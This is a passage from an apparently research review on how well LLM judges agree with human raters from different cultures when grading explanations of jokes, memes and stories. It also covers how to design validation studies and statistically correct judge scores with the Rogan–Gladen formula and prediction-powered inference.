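| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

Every judge agreed closely with the Luo raters, so a judge can sometimes match local opinion without a reference. But the same judges, using the same rubric, did much worse elsewhere. So scoring whole texts and measuring correlation doesn't guarantee good agreement, which makes it more likely that the norms supplied in CURE explain much of its success. The comparison with CURE is imperfect because these stories also had pictures and came from different models.

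Luo and Kikuyu are both Kenyan communities, and both sets of stories were in English. A researcher who checked a judge only against Luo raters and then used it for all of Kenya would have overestimated its reliability.

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low AmaXhosa correlations, because the average of the two raters had a reliability of 0.77, which would allow a correlation of up to about 0.88. But there were only 40 stories per community, so a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.58, and the judges' agreement with AmaXhosa opinion could be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

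For Xichangana, the main problem is that the judges scored the stories too high. Their average scores were between 60 and 69 points, the rubric's range for stories that fit the culture well, while raters gave nearly all the same stories low marks. The raters' marks varied little, which helps to explain the modest correlations but not the judges' high scores.

The raters' comments suggest what the judges overlooked. The stories were in fluent Portuguese, but one rater noticed that their frequent gerunds sounded Brazilian. Another objected to a character who wore a hat to a medical consultation, which people there consider disrespectful. A third couldn't find any cultural markers. A judge that only looks for fluent Portuguese and a plausible African setting would miss all of this. Xichangana was the only community whose stories were not in English, so the study can't separate the effects of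 language and culture on the judges' leniency.

Raters elsewhere also often complained about omission. One AmaXhosa rater described a story as one that "anybody from any culture could narrate". An explanation of a proverb can fail in the same way if it gives a moral that would suit any country. The judge in the Igbo study also gave generous scores to answers that a native speaker found culturally empty.

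### Judges that are stricter than people

The judges were stricter than people on the Kikuyu stories. Arif and colleagues found the same pattern in the two judges that graded their models' advice, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both received the documented norm and labelled each answer as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with it. Three people labelled a sample of the answers using the same information, producing 105 labels on 65 answers.

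The judges matched 86–87% of the human labels, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. When a judge labelled an answer aligned, people agreed 96% of the time, so in most disagreements people rated the answer more favourably than the judge did. Arif and colleagues conclude that their models' scores are, if anything, too low.

The written norm may cause this strictness. One norm is that Indonesians don't open gifts as soon as they receive them. If a model advises the host to put the present aside unless the guest asks to see it opened, a person might accept this as sensible, while a judge comparing it closely with the norm might call it only partially aligned. The riddle judges discussed two sections earlier similarly rejected valid answers that differed from the reference, so providing a reference can replace one kind of error with another.

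The two judges agreed with each other on 94.4% of all answers, more often than either agreed with people, so they are probably too strict in some of the same ways.

### Chinese jokes without a reference

Chumor (He et al.) tests judges directly on explanations of jokes. The jokes come from Ruo Zhi Ba, a Chinese forum known for absurd wordplay, and GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4 Turbo wrote the explanations. Five of the researchers, all native Chinese speakers, decided by majority vote whether each of the 3,339 explanations fully explained its joke, and about 56% did not. Ten models from 2024 then judged the same explanations without a reference.

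The best language model judge in Chumor reached 60.3% accuracy, barely above the 56% it would get by rejecting every explanation. Chumor also compares its judges with raters from the culture. Three native speakers who were new to the project averaged 78.3% on a sample of 200 explanations, so they disagreed with Chumor's labels on about one in five.

In Chumor, GPT-4o accepted 80% of the bad explanations. Its overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 93% of the good ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that an explanation was good. In HumorBench, the same model rejected 86% of bad explanations when it was given the element to look for. The two tests differ in language and difficulty, and Chumor's requirement of a full explanation is stricter, but the gap is so large that the lack of a reference in Chumor is probably a major cause.

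However, lack of cultural knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the judges did just as badly on puns. In a sample of 200 jokes, the ten judges averaged about 55% accuracy on both puns and jokes that needed cultural knowledge, and about 65% on jokes that depended on a situation.

A judge can also recognise the point of a joke and still accept an explanation that misses it. In one joke, a cannibal chef checking ingredients remarks that there are plenty of adults but not many children. The remark puns on a common Chinese saying about magnanimity, which the explanation didn't mention. GPT-4o correctly rejected the explanation when asked only for a verdict. When asked to reason first, it identified the pun but still judged the explanation complete.

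Asking for reasoning raised the share of bad explanations that GPT-4o accepted to 85%, and raised ERNIE's share from 60% to 97%. ERNIE was an unreliable judge even though its knowledge of Chinese culture seemed better than GPT-4o's. Only 10.5% of ERNIE's own explanations contained a cultural error, compared with 29.5% of GPT-4o's. Both models also graded some of their own explanations, so self-preference may have added to their leniency.

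### South Asian memes

*MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between judges and people. The benchmark contains 1,000 memes in Bengali, Hindi and English, many of them about cricket, films or everyday life in South Asia. Each comes with three human explanations and a short note on its cultural background. One meme makes fun of two Bangladeshi cricketers for the same blunder, breaking the stumps before catching the ball.

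Gemini 2.5 Pro scored explanations by nine models from 1 to 5, and three people rated explanations of 100 memes in each language. The nine models' average scores from Gemini had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their average human ratings. This figure doesn't measure agreement on individual explanations. The models ranged from very weak to strong, so ranking them roughly correctly was fairly easy. A second judge, the text-only model Qwen3-32B, reached 0.98 even though it can't see the memes.

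A judge could achieve such correlations and still misgrade many individual explanations, as long as its errors averaged out or affected every model equally. The 0.92 correlation therefore supports using the judge to rank these models, but it doesn't show that the judge can detect whether a particular explanation explains the cricketers' mistake correctly.

The judge's scores did reflect the value of local knowledge. When the evaluated models also received the background note, the judge's average score rose from 2.57 to 3.43, and the human average rose similarly, from about 2.75 to 3.54. The judge's averages were slightly lower than the human ones in both conditions, although it scored all the memes and people rated only a sample.

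On Bengali memes, the notes corrected only 22% of Gemma 3 12B's errors caused by a lack of cultural knowledge and 15% of those caused by language problems such as mixed scripts and wordplay. Background information may likewise help a judge only partly. MemeBench's separate checklists would at least show which part of the explanation had failed.

It is unclear whether the judge's scores were close to those of South Asian readers. Dipto and colleagues describe the people who wrote the explanations as university students who knew the region's memes, but they report only the number of raters in the human evaluation. By contrast, *DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025), a study of texts adapted for Indian readers, reports that its five raters came from Chhattisgarh, West Bengal, Maharashtra, Delhi and Kerala, and that each had lived there for at least 20 years.

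## Agreement with which culture's raters

Where raters come from matters because raters can agree within their own group and still disagree with another group. Suppose readers from two countries score four explanations of the same joke from 1 to 5. Group A hears the joke as affectionate teasing, and group B hears it as an insult. Explanations 1 and 2 call it teasing, and 3 and 4 call it an insult. Within each group, everyone gives the same scores.

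| Explanation | Group A | Group B | Average of both groups | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Judge X gives every explanation a 3, which matches the combined average exactly but is 1.5 points away from each group on average. Judge Y matches group A exactly and misses group B by 3 points, so its error against the combined average is 1.5. A researcher who reported only the error against the combined average would pick judge X, even though it can't tell the explanations apart. Judge Y would seem perfect to a researcher who had recruited only group A and hopeless to one who had recruited only group B. Reporting a judge's error against each group separately would show this conflict, which is lost if the report says only that the judge "agrees with humans".

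### The same images, rated in two countries

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOIR DIRE, a benchmark built around real conflicts of this kind. Each of its 626 items pairs an image with a question that asks for an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the images show American food, fashion or architecture, and half show mainland Chinese counterparts. One subject is convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and mainland Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. The items contain no jokes or explanations, so this evidence is indirect.

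Five raters from the United States and five from mainland China answered the questions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 within the US group and 0.74 within the Chinese group, but the two groups' ratings correlated at −0.12 (95% interval −0.20 to −0.04). The groups differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 points on Chinese food. They agreed on which culture each image belonged to but valued the images differently.

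Both groups gave high ratings (4 or more) to 227 items and low ratings (2 or less) to 39. Lee and colleagues class the other 360 as contested.

Six judges rated all the items. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout come from American developers, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. A judge's error against a group is the average distance between its ratings and the group's consensus. The first measure of tilt compares the two errors:

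Δ = error against US raters − error against Chinese raters

A positive Δ means that the judge is closer to the Chinese raters. The other measure, T, places the judge's rating on a line with the Chinese consensus at −1 and the US consensus at +1. For example, if the Chinese raters give an image 4, the US raters give it 2 and the judge gives it 3.5, the judge's error is 0.5 relative to the Chinese raters and 1.5 relative to the US raters. Δ is then +1.0, and T is −0.5 if the line is evenly spaced.

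Across all the images, the judges' average error was 1.37 against the US raters and 1.03 against the Chinese raters, so Δ was +0.34. The results differed greatly between the two sets of images.

| Images | Error against US raters | Error against Chinese raters | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | −0.23 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | +0.89 |

These results also show how the usual benchmark, agreement between people, can mislead. The highest weighted kappa between a judge and the group it matched better was only 0.27, but kappa between the two groups of people was below zero. A researcher who compared those figures could wrongly conclude that the judge agreed with people better than people agree with each other, although the 0.27 measures its agreement with only one group.

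### How a missing low end can look like a cultural lean

A lean towards Chinese raters is surprising, because earlier work mostly found a Western default. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, had GPT-4o rate social rules drawn from film plots, first with no cultural instruction and then as a person from each of four countries. They compared its default ratings with each persona's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. The persona ratings came from GPT-4o, not real people, but the result fits the common expectation of a Western default.

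The judges in VOIR DIRE behaved differently largely because they rarely used the low end of the scale. Only 6–16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2, depending on the judge. On the 213 items where the US raters' consensus was 2 or lower, the judges went that low only 10–24% of the time. This scale compression brings a judge closer to whichever group liked the image more, even if the judge has no preference between cultures.

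The human ratings fit this explanation. US raters scored the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, and Chinese raters scored the Chinese images 0.85 points higher than the American ones. Combined with the average distances between the groups, these figures imply that US raters scored the American images 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than Chinese raters did, and that Chinese raters scored the Chinese images 1.7 to 2.2 points higher than US raters did. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The judges averaged about 4 on both sets, which put them nearer the US raters on American images and nearer the Chinese raters on Chinese images. They were closer to the Chinese raters overall because the two groups were further apart on the Chinese images.

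The direction of the lean therefore depends on the choice of items. Lee and colleagues chose items on which the groups disagreed, and they acknowledge that the direction reflects which group rated most of those items more generously. With more images that Americans liked and Chinese raters disliked, the same judges could have appeared to have a Western bias.

A small check with real photographs suggests how easily this could happen. The judges leaned towards the Chinese raters by 0.18 points on 30 photographs of Chinese subjects, and towards the US raters by 0.39 points on 30 photographs of American subjects. Lee and colleagues present this as a replication of their main pattern. Averaged over all 60 photographs, however, the judges leaned towards the US raters by about 0.1 points, the opposite of the main result. With so few photographs, that reversal could be chance, but it is a good reason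 not to describe these judges as generally favouring Chinese raters.

Judges also tend to give few low scores and many tied ones when no cultures are being compared. The Oogiri judges gave middling or high marks to replies taken from an unrelated prompt. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges that scored chatbot answers one at a time often gave the better and the worse answer the same mark. A researcher should therefore check whether a judge still favours the same group on items that this group rated lower before calling the judge culturally biased.

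### The lean that remained

Lee and colleagues argue that the judges have a second fault, a default towards one culture's norms that scale compression can't fully explain. Their evidence comes mainly from attempts to shift the judges' ratings with personas, such as an instruction to answer as a typical American. The table shows the average tilt on Chinese images, where −1 is the Chinese consensus and +1 is the US consensus.

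| Prompts | T on Chinese images |
|---|---|
| All prompts, without examples | −0.35 |
| American personas only, without examples | −0.20 |
| All prompts, with rated examples | −0.44 to −0.40 |
| American personas only, with rated examples | −0.37 to −0.30 |

Judges agreed somewhat better with raters from an image's own culture when their persona matched that culture, with an error of 0.81 compared with 1.09 when it didn't. But on Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese raters even with an American persona. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint between the two groups of raters, with a score of +0.13.

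This is weaker evidence of a separate cultural lean than it seems, because the personas barely reduced the compression of scores. On the 213 items that US raters disliked, even the most effective American persona raised the share of low ratings to only 22–27%. The remaining compression may therefore account for the remaining lean. Five judges also moved further under Chinese personas than under American ones, which Lee and colleagues see as a sign of a default. But on most Chinese images, moving towards the US raters means giving lower scores, which these judges seldom do.

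The correlations are better evidence, because they don't depend on how high or low a judge rates overall. All six judges' ratings correlated more closely with the Chinese raters' than with the US raters'. This still isn't conclusive, because a judge that gives every disliked image a 3 also correlates less with raters who use the bottom of the scale.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, separated score compression from disagreement with human raters more clearly by removing the compression. They trained three open models to judge health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Before training, the standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.32 times that of the human scores. After training, it was 1.08 times as large, but the average correlation with human scores had risen only from 0.08 to 0.13. Widening the spread of scores therefore did little to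 bring the models' judgments into line with people's. However, the study doesn't show that the models favour one culture, and the dataset merges its human raters into one pool, so it can't show how much of the remaining disagreement is due to noise in the human scores.

### Examples, language and the developer's country

Showing a judge examples rated by a particular group might bring its scores closer to that group's. Lee and colleagues added five rated images to each prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5. The ratings came from either US or Chinese raters, and the images showed either American or Chinese subjects.

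All four combinations made the lean on Chinese images worse. Low ratings did not become more common, even though every prompt included a 1 and a 2 among its examples, and the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. Switching the example ratings between US and Chinese raters made little difference, changing T by at most 0.04. When the examples were American images rated by Americans, the judges' error on Chinese images rose by 0.09 points against the US raters and fell by 0.09 against the Chinese raters. The examples seem to have raised the judges' scores generally without teaching them either group's preferences.

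The language of the prompt also made little difference, changing correlations with the human ratings by less than 0.06. Claude came closest of any judge to the US raters on Chinese images, with an error of 1.26 when given an American persona written in Chinese.

The developer's country had a small effect on which raters a judge agreed with. After adjustment for the image and the prompt, judges from American developers leaned about 0.10 points less towards the Chinese raters than judges from Chinese developers did. The difference was not significant when Lee and colleagues used correlations instead of errors, and three judges from each country are too few to represent their countries' models. Individual models often broke the pattern. Of all the judges, GPT-5.5 with its best prompt agreed least with the US raters on Chinese images, and the Chinese model GLM-5 agreed most with them on American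 images. Family preference is unlikely to explain these results, because a Google model generated the images and no judge came from Google.

Personas also risk replacing a culture's views with a stereotype. Chinese raters in the study by Liu and colleagues moderately agreed with the rule "It is bad to work all of the time." GPT-4o most often disagreed with it when asked to answer as a Chinese person. Mentioning the country did not clearly improve the rules GPT-4o wrote itself, perhaps because the film plots already revealed the setting.

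Checking a persona with another judge can also be hard. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), three Singaporeans or long-term residents compared answers that models wrote in the role of local people. A judge agreed with them fairly well on which answer better matched a recorded value (weighted kappa 0.631) but much less on which had the more authentic tone and reasoning (0.318).

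### What ten raters can represent

VOIR DIRE's raters were between 24 and 30 years old, used social media for at least ten hours a week and knew both cultures well. Lee and colleagues think that this familiarity made the two groups more alike than two monocultural groups would have been. It may also have made each group unusual for its country. An alpha of 0.86 among five similar young adults is good evidence that they share a standard, but not that other Americans do.

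Lee and colleagues used generated images to keep the lighting and composition similar, which made the images less realistic. The gap between the groups was a little smaller on the real photographs (1.53 points) than on the matching generated images (1.72 points). A more basic limit is that whether a meal looks appealing is a matter of taste, while an explanation of a joke can be plainly wrong. The findings therefore probably apply better to tone, connotation and offensiveness than to whether an explanation identifies a pun.

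In many countries, five raters may not share a standard. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, recruited five people in each of 12 countries to decide whether an AI system had shown a problem such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. Weighted kappa between raters from the same country was 0.54 in Nigeria but only 0.13 in India and 0.10 in France. A French majority label in that study is therefore a poor predictor of what another French rater would choose.

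The national majorities also differed from one another, and all 12 agreed on only one of 11 questions. For example, raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes. Some of these differences may come from the scenarios, because each country's raters saw a version adapted to their own culture. The judges' labels varied less between countries than the human labels did. The judges agreed best with raters in countries where the raters agreed with each other, so low agreement elsewhere may partly reflect disagreement among the raters.

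### Whose ratings should count

One view is that priority should go to raters from the culture that the joke or proverb comes from. Nguyen and colleagues followed it by having native speakers grade answers to their own communities' riddles, and so did *JuICE* with its annotators from four countries. These raters are the most likely to know the superstition or historical event that the meaning depends on, but they don't always agree. In the riddle study, kappa between two native speakers on whether an answer was correct ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. A study with a single local rater, such as SPLIT, can't distinguish a community's view from one person's.

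*iSarcasm* (2019) uses an even narrower standard, the writer's intention. It cites an earlier study in which Indian and American annotators disagreed about sarcasm more often than annotators of the same nationality did, and argues that outsiders' labels may miss what the author meant. An author can settle whether a remark was sarcastic, but nobody can settle the meaning of a proverb or an old joke in this way, and an author's intention does not show whether an explanation is clear.

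Another answer is to choose raters from the system's intended audience. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) accepts that a fairly uniform panel may be best when a system is meant for a specific group. By this standard, the North American annotators in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a test of 54 judges, would suit a product for North Americans, but the study acknowledges that their ratings may reflect their own cultural perspective.

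Explanations are often for people who didn't get the joke. A Chinese reader can judge whether an explanation of the hair-extension joke describes the superstition correctly, but someone who has never heard of the superstition is a better judge of whether the explanation makes the joke understandable. Averaging their scores would mix up the explanation's accuracy with its clarity.

Outside such special cases, Loakman and colleagues favour deliberately recruiting a mix of raters. They reject the idea that native speakers, or any other majority group, are the "gold standard". They also found that few researchers report enough to show whose opinion they measured. Of 17 papers in which people evaluated machine-written humour, irony or sarcasm, only seven gave any information about the raters' backgrounds. Four gave location or nationality, and none gave age or gender.

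A mixed pool still needs separate results for each group, because its average depends on how many raters come from each. With eight raters from group A and two from group B, the four explanations at the start of this section would average 4.2, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.8, scores that mostly reflect group A's ratings. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each reference pool and treating the difference as a property of the judge.

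### Disagreement and determinate jokes

Some researchers go further and treat disagreement, even within a group, as information to keep. *EPIC* (2023) presents a collection of ironic and non-ironic texts and reports that perceptions of irony varied between generations and nationalities. Models trained on different groups' labels behaved very differently and were generally more confident than models trained on all the groups' labels together. Merging the labels had apparently combined several coherent views into a less coherent one.

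Even one person may find two ratings reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forced choice conceals this. If a rater and a judge would each accept either "pass" or "fail" for an explanation, but the rater chooses "fail" and the judge chooses "pass", the results record a disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every rating they find reasonable. In their test of five commercial models that rated toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

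But some disagreement is error. If half the raters have never heard of the Chinese haircut superstition, they may accept the explanation based on an invented pun about New Year blessings. A method that preserved their votes as a second cultural perspective would reward a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues' framework separates inattention from real differences in interpretation, but a careful rater who lacks the background knowledge could endorse the wrong answer every time.

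A single standard is easiest to justify when a joke depends on a specific mechanism. An explanation of the food-colouring joke that never mentions "died" is incomplete in any country. The accuracy and completeness scores that Loakman and colleagues used for 600 jokes suit such jokes. *Puns Lost in Translation* similarly has a judge assess separately whether a translated pun keeps its meaning and its wordplay, because a general humour score does little to show where a pun was lost.

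Judges also do better when a criterion has a checkable answer. Mukherjee and colleagues used a second set of answers in Indian languages, this time with three raters each. The judge–human correlation was 88% of the human–human correlation on whether an answer met verifiable requirements, but only 66% on whether it contained made-up content and 58% on whether its language was acceptable. Only one of the criteria was verifiable, so something else about it may partly explain the difference.

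Grading an explanation of a single joke can require both a reference answer and separate scores for each group of raters. In the joke about the uncle who returns to life, a reference can state whether the haircut superstition explains his return, because that question has one right answer. Readers may differ on whether the joke is playful or in bad taste, so scores for that part of the explanation should stay separate for each group.

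## Designing a validation study and correcting judge scores

A judge that grades well for one group of readers may grade badly for another, so researchers need to measure its errors separately for each group. They do this in a validation study, in which people and the judge score the same sample of explanations. If researchers draw the sample carefully, they can also use it to correct the judge's scores for the many explanations that no person reads.

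### Sampling by culture, joke type and model

A judge's error rates can differ between cultures, between puns and topical jokes, and between evaluated models, so the sample needs enough explanations of each kind. A study with two cultures, three types of joke and four evaluated models has 24 combinations, and ten explanations for each would give 240 in total. That is 120 explanations per culture and 60 per model, which is enough to roughly estimate the error rate for each culture and each model, but ten explanations are far too few to assess any single combination.

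A validation study can miss differences in how well a judge grades different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology exam questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A validation study that sampled only Qwen's answers would have missed that this judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma.

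Researchers should also add more jokes rather than more explanations of the same jokes. A judge that misinterprets a joke will probably misgrade several explanations of it, so ten explanations of one joke provide much less information than one explanation of each of ten jokes. For the same reason, researchers who compute a bootstrap interval by repeatedly resampling the data should resample whole jokes, each with all its explanations.

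### How easy items flatter a judge

Suppose a judge picks the better of two explanations in 98% of easy pairs and 65% of difficult ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.7% if nine tenths of the pairs are easy, but 68.3% if only one tenth are.

Two studies of machine-written humour made very different choices here. Both concern the quality of the humour, so they are indirect evidence about explanations. *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 400 pairs of humorous image captions, each with a good reference caption and a worse one, usually a poor output from another model. The gap in quality was large in half the pairs and smaller in the rest. All three judges did worse on the closer pairs, and GPT-5.1 did best on both kinds in both English and Chinese.

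Reporting the two halves separately was a good decision, but even the closer pairs mostly compare a screened reference with weak model output. A judge might do well on them by recognising the references' style alone. The paper calls these references human, but it also describes how models generated candidate captions, automatic checks screened them and people spot-checked the results. Xu and colleagues also fixed the right answers in advance, so the test has no measure of agreement between human raters to compare with the judge's results.

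The models that Xu and colleagues wanted to rank were much closer in quality. With a Western cultural context, their own model averaged 6.63 out of 10 and GPT-4o averaged 6.76. A judge's success at rejecting poor captions is little evidence that it can tell these two models apart.

*HumorRank* used 90 harder pairs, in which both texts were serious attempts at a joke about the same news headline. Three people chose the funnier joke without knowing which models had written them, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.416. Alpha between any two people ranged from 0.334 to 0.446, while alpha between the Llama judge and each person ranged from 0.434 to 0.458. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. *HumorRank* reports no significant difference between the two kinds of agreement (p = 0.808), but with 90 pairs a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The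 jokes were all in English.

HumorRank's two judges, Llama and Qwen, agreed less on harder comparisons. Their alpha was 0.658 over all 25,200 tournament comparisons but 0.505 on the 90 pairs. Even some of those pairs may have been fairly easy, because 47 deliberately matched models from different parts of the ranking. A validation set should therefore have roughly the same mix of easy and difficult items as the evaluation, or the report should give results for each level of difficulty.

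### Recruiting and blinding raters

Nationality alone doesn't guarantee that a rater knows what a joke depends on. Researchers can check this by asking each rater to explain the joke before reading any model's explanation. Someone who doesn't mention the haircut superstition shouldn't rate the accuracy of an explanation of the hair-extension joke. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* recommends that researchers report how they selected raters, what languages and subjects the raters know, and which population they represent.

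Raters should not see which model wrote an explanation, what the judge decided or how other raters voted. The judge's decision is the easiest of these to forget to hide. In JuICE, native speakers accepted most of the errors that models proposed, and some speakers may have been deferring to a fluent argument.

At least two people should rate every explanation independently, and three if the researchers plan to use the alternative annotator test described below. Their ratings show how well people agree. The raters can then discuss their disagreements and agree on the single label per explanation that the correction methods require. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the human verdict as the truth and assumes that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. This is reasonable when the question is whether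 an explanation mentions a pun. When cultures disagree on the answer, such as whether a joke is affectionate, researchers should calculate the judge's error rates separately against each group's labels.

### Choosing the judge on one set and testing it on another

Researchers usually try several judges, prompts and scales, and they will overestimate how well the best combination performs if they report its result on the data they used to choose it. They should set some jokes aside, make every choice using the rest, and then run the chosen judge once on the jokes they set aside. All explanations of a joke must stay in the same set. Otherwise, they might adjust the prompt to fix a mistake about one joke and then test it on that joke again.

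HumorRank tried several judging formats before settling on a structured comparison of pairs. It first had a judge score each joke separately. A combined score out of 100, based on four criteria, came out at exactly 70 for 88.5% of the jokes, and for 30.8% of the headlines every joke tied. On a scale from 1 to 20, 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16. An early prompt for comparing pairs produced ties about 62% of the time. In the final, more structured version, the judge also names the comic mechanisms of the winning joke and the failings of the losing one.

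GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were rejected as judges after a pilot in which each chose its own jokes in 87.5% of the comparisons that included them. The pilot used five headlines, which gave each judge only 40 such comparisons. In the full tournament on the same benchmark, the Llama judge gave GPT-5 a win rate of 84.0%, so GPT-5 may have preferred its own jokes mainly because they were better. The evidence of bias is stronger for Gemini, whose win rate under Llama was 62.6%. A small pilot can catch a judge that gives everything the same score, but it is less reliable for detecting bias.

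### Correcting a pass rate

If the judge's verdict is pass or fail, researchers can use its error rates to estimate the true pass rate:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges. It reverses the earlier HumorBench calculation by estimating the true rate from the judged rate, using the judge's sensitivity (the share of good explanations it passes) and specificity (the share of bad ones it rejects).

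The error rates used to correct a judge's scores must come from the same culture as the jokes whose explanations it scores. Suppose 60% of a model's explanations are good for jokes from culture A, but only 40% for jokes from culture B. The judge's sensitivity is 95% in both cultures. Its specificity is 90% in A but 60% in B, where it often fails to notice that a local reference is missing.

- In culture A, the judge passes 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 61% of the explanations.
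- In culture B, it passes 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 62%.

The 20-point gap has vanished, and the model seems to do equally well in both cultures. Correcting each result with that culture's own error rates recovers the truth:

- For culture A, (0.61 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.51 / 0.85 = 60%.
- For culture B, (0.62 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.55 = 40%.

If researchers have human labels only from culture A and apply its error rates to B, they get 0.52 / 0.85, or about 61%. This corrected figure is almost as wrong as the raw score. Combining labels from both cultures doesn't help much either. With equal random samples from A and B, the combined specificity would be 72%, and the corrected rates would be about 49% for A and 51% for B. The overall average of 50% would be right, but the gap between the cultures would still be missing.

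Fiedler found the same problem in real data when comparing evaluated models instead of cultures. Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction made the error much larger, and the interval still excluded the true difference.

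The lack of a significant difference in error rates does not justify using the same rates for both models. In mathematics, Fiedler's interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero for both judges. The models were almost exactly tied, but the shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and its interval again excluded the true difference.

### How correction widens uncertainty

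The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance:

Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the judged pass rate among n explanations and θ is the corrected rate. The judge's specificity, q₀, is estimated from m₀ bad explanations, and its sensitivity, q₁, from m₁ good ones. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, so every source of uncertainty contributes more when the judge is weak.

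Suppose the judge scores 1,000 explanations from each culture in the example, and native speakers label another 200 from each, chosen at random. The table shows the expected results with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Method | Culture A | Culture B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 61% ± 3.0 | 62% ± 3.0 | −1 ± 4.3 |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 60% ± 5.5 | 61% ± 5.4 | −1 ± 5.0 |
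| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% ± 5.5 | 40% ± 11.6 | 20 ± 12.8 |
| Human labels alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 40% ± 6.8 | 20 ± 9.6 |

The two methods that get the gap wrong have the narrowest intervals. The margins of error cover only sampling noise, so they don't show that these methods are biased.

In culture B, the corrected judge scores give a less precise estimate than the 200 human labels alone. Having the judge score more explanations would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 10.2 points. More human labels would help. With only 50 labels per culture, the margin for the gap would be about 23 points, too wide to show that the gap exists.

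Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's scores gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the judge to have any advantage, and the advantage is greatest when about half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test. By the same criterion, HumorBench's judge would help if a model's true pass rate were 80% but not if it were 90%. For the Chinese jokes in Chumor, GPT-4o's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only about 0.13, so correcting its scores would multiply any error in the judged rate by almost eight.

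### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without calculating sensitivity or specificity. It subtracts the judge's average from the human average in the labelled sample, then adds the difference to the judge's average over all the explanations. In culture B, the judge passes 62% of all the explanations. In the labelled sample, people pass 40% and the judge passes 62%, a difference of −22 points, so the corrected rate is 40%. The method also works for scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5.

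A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge receives:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on labelled items)

The researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is near 0 and the estimate is essentially the human average, so a weak judge harms the estimate far less than it does in the Rogan–Gladen formula. In the constructed example, PPI++ would give a margin of about 4.3 points in culture A and 5.9 in B, both narrower than with human labels alone. The gap between the cultures would be 20 ± 7.2 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which methods of this kind are more precise than corrections based on error rates.

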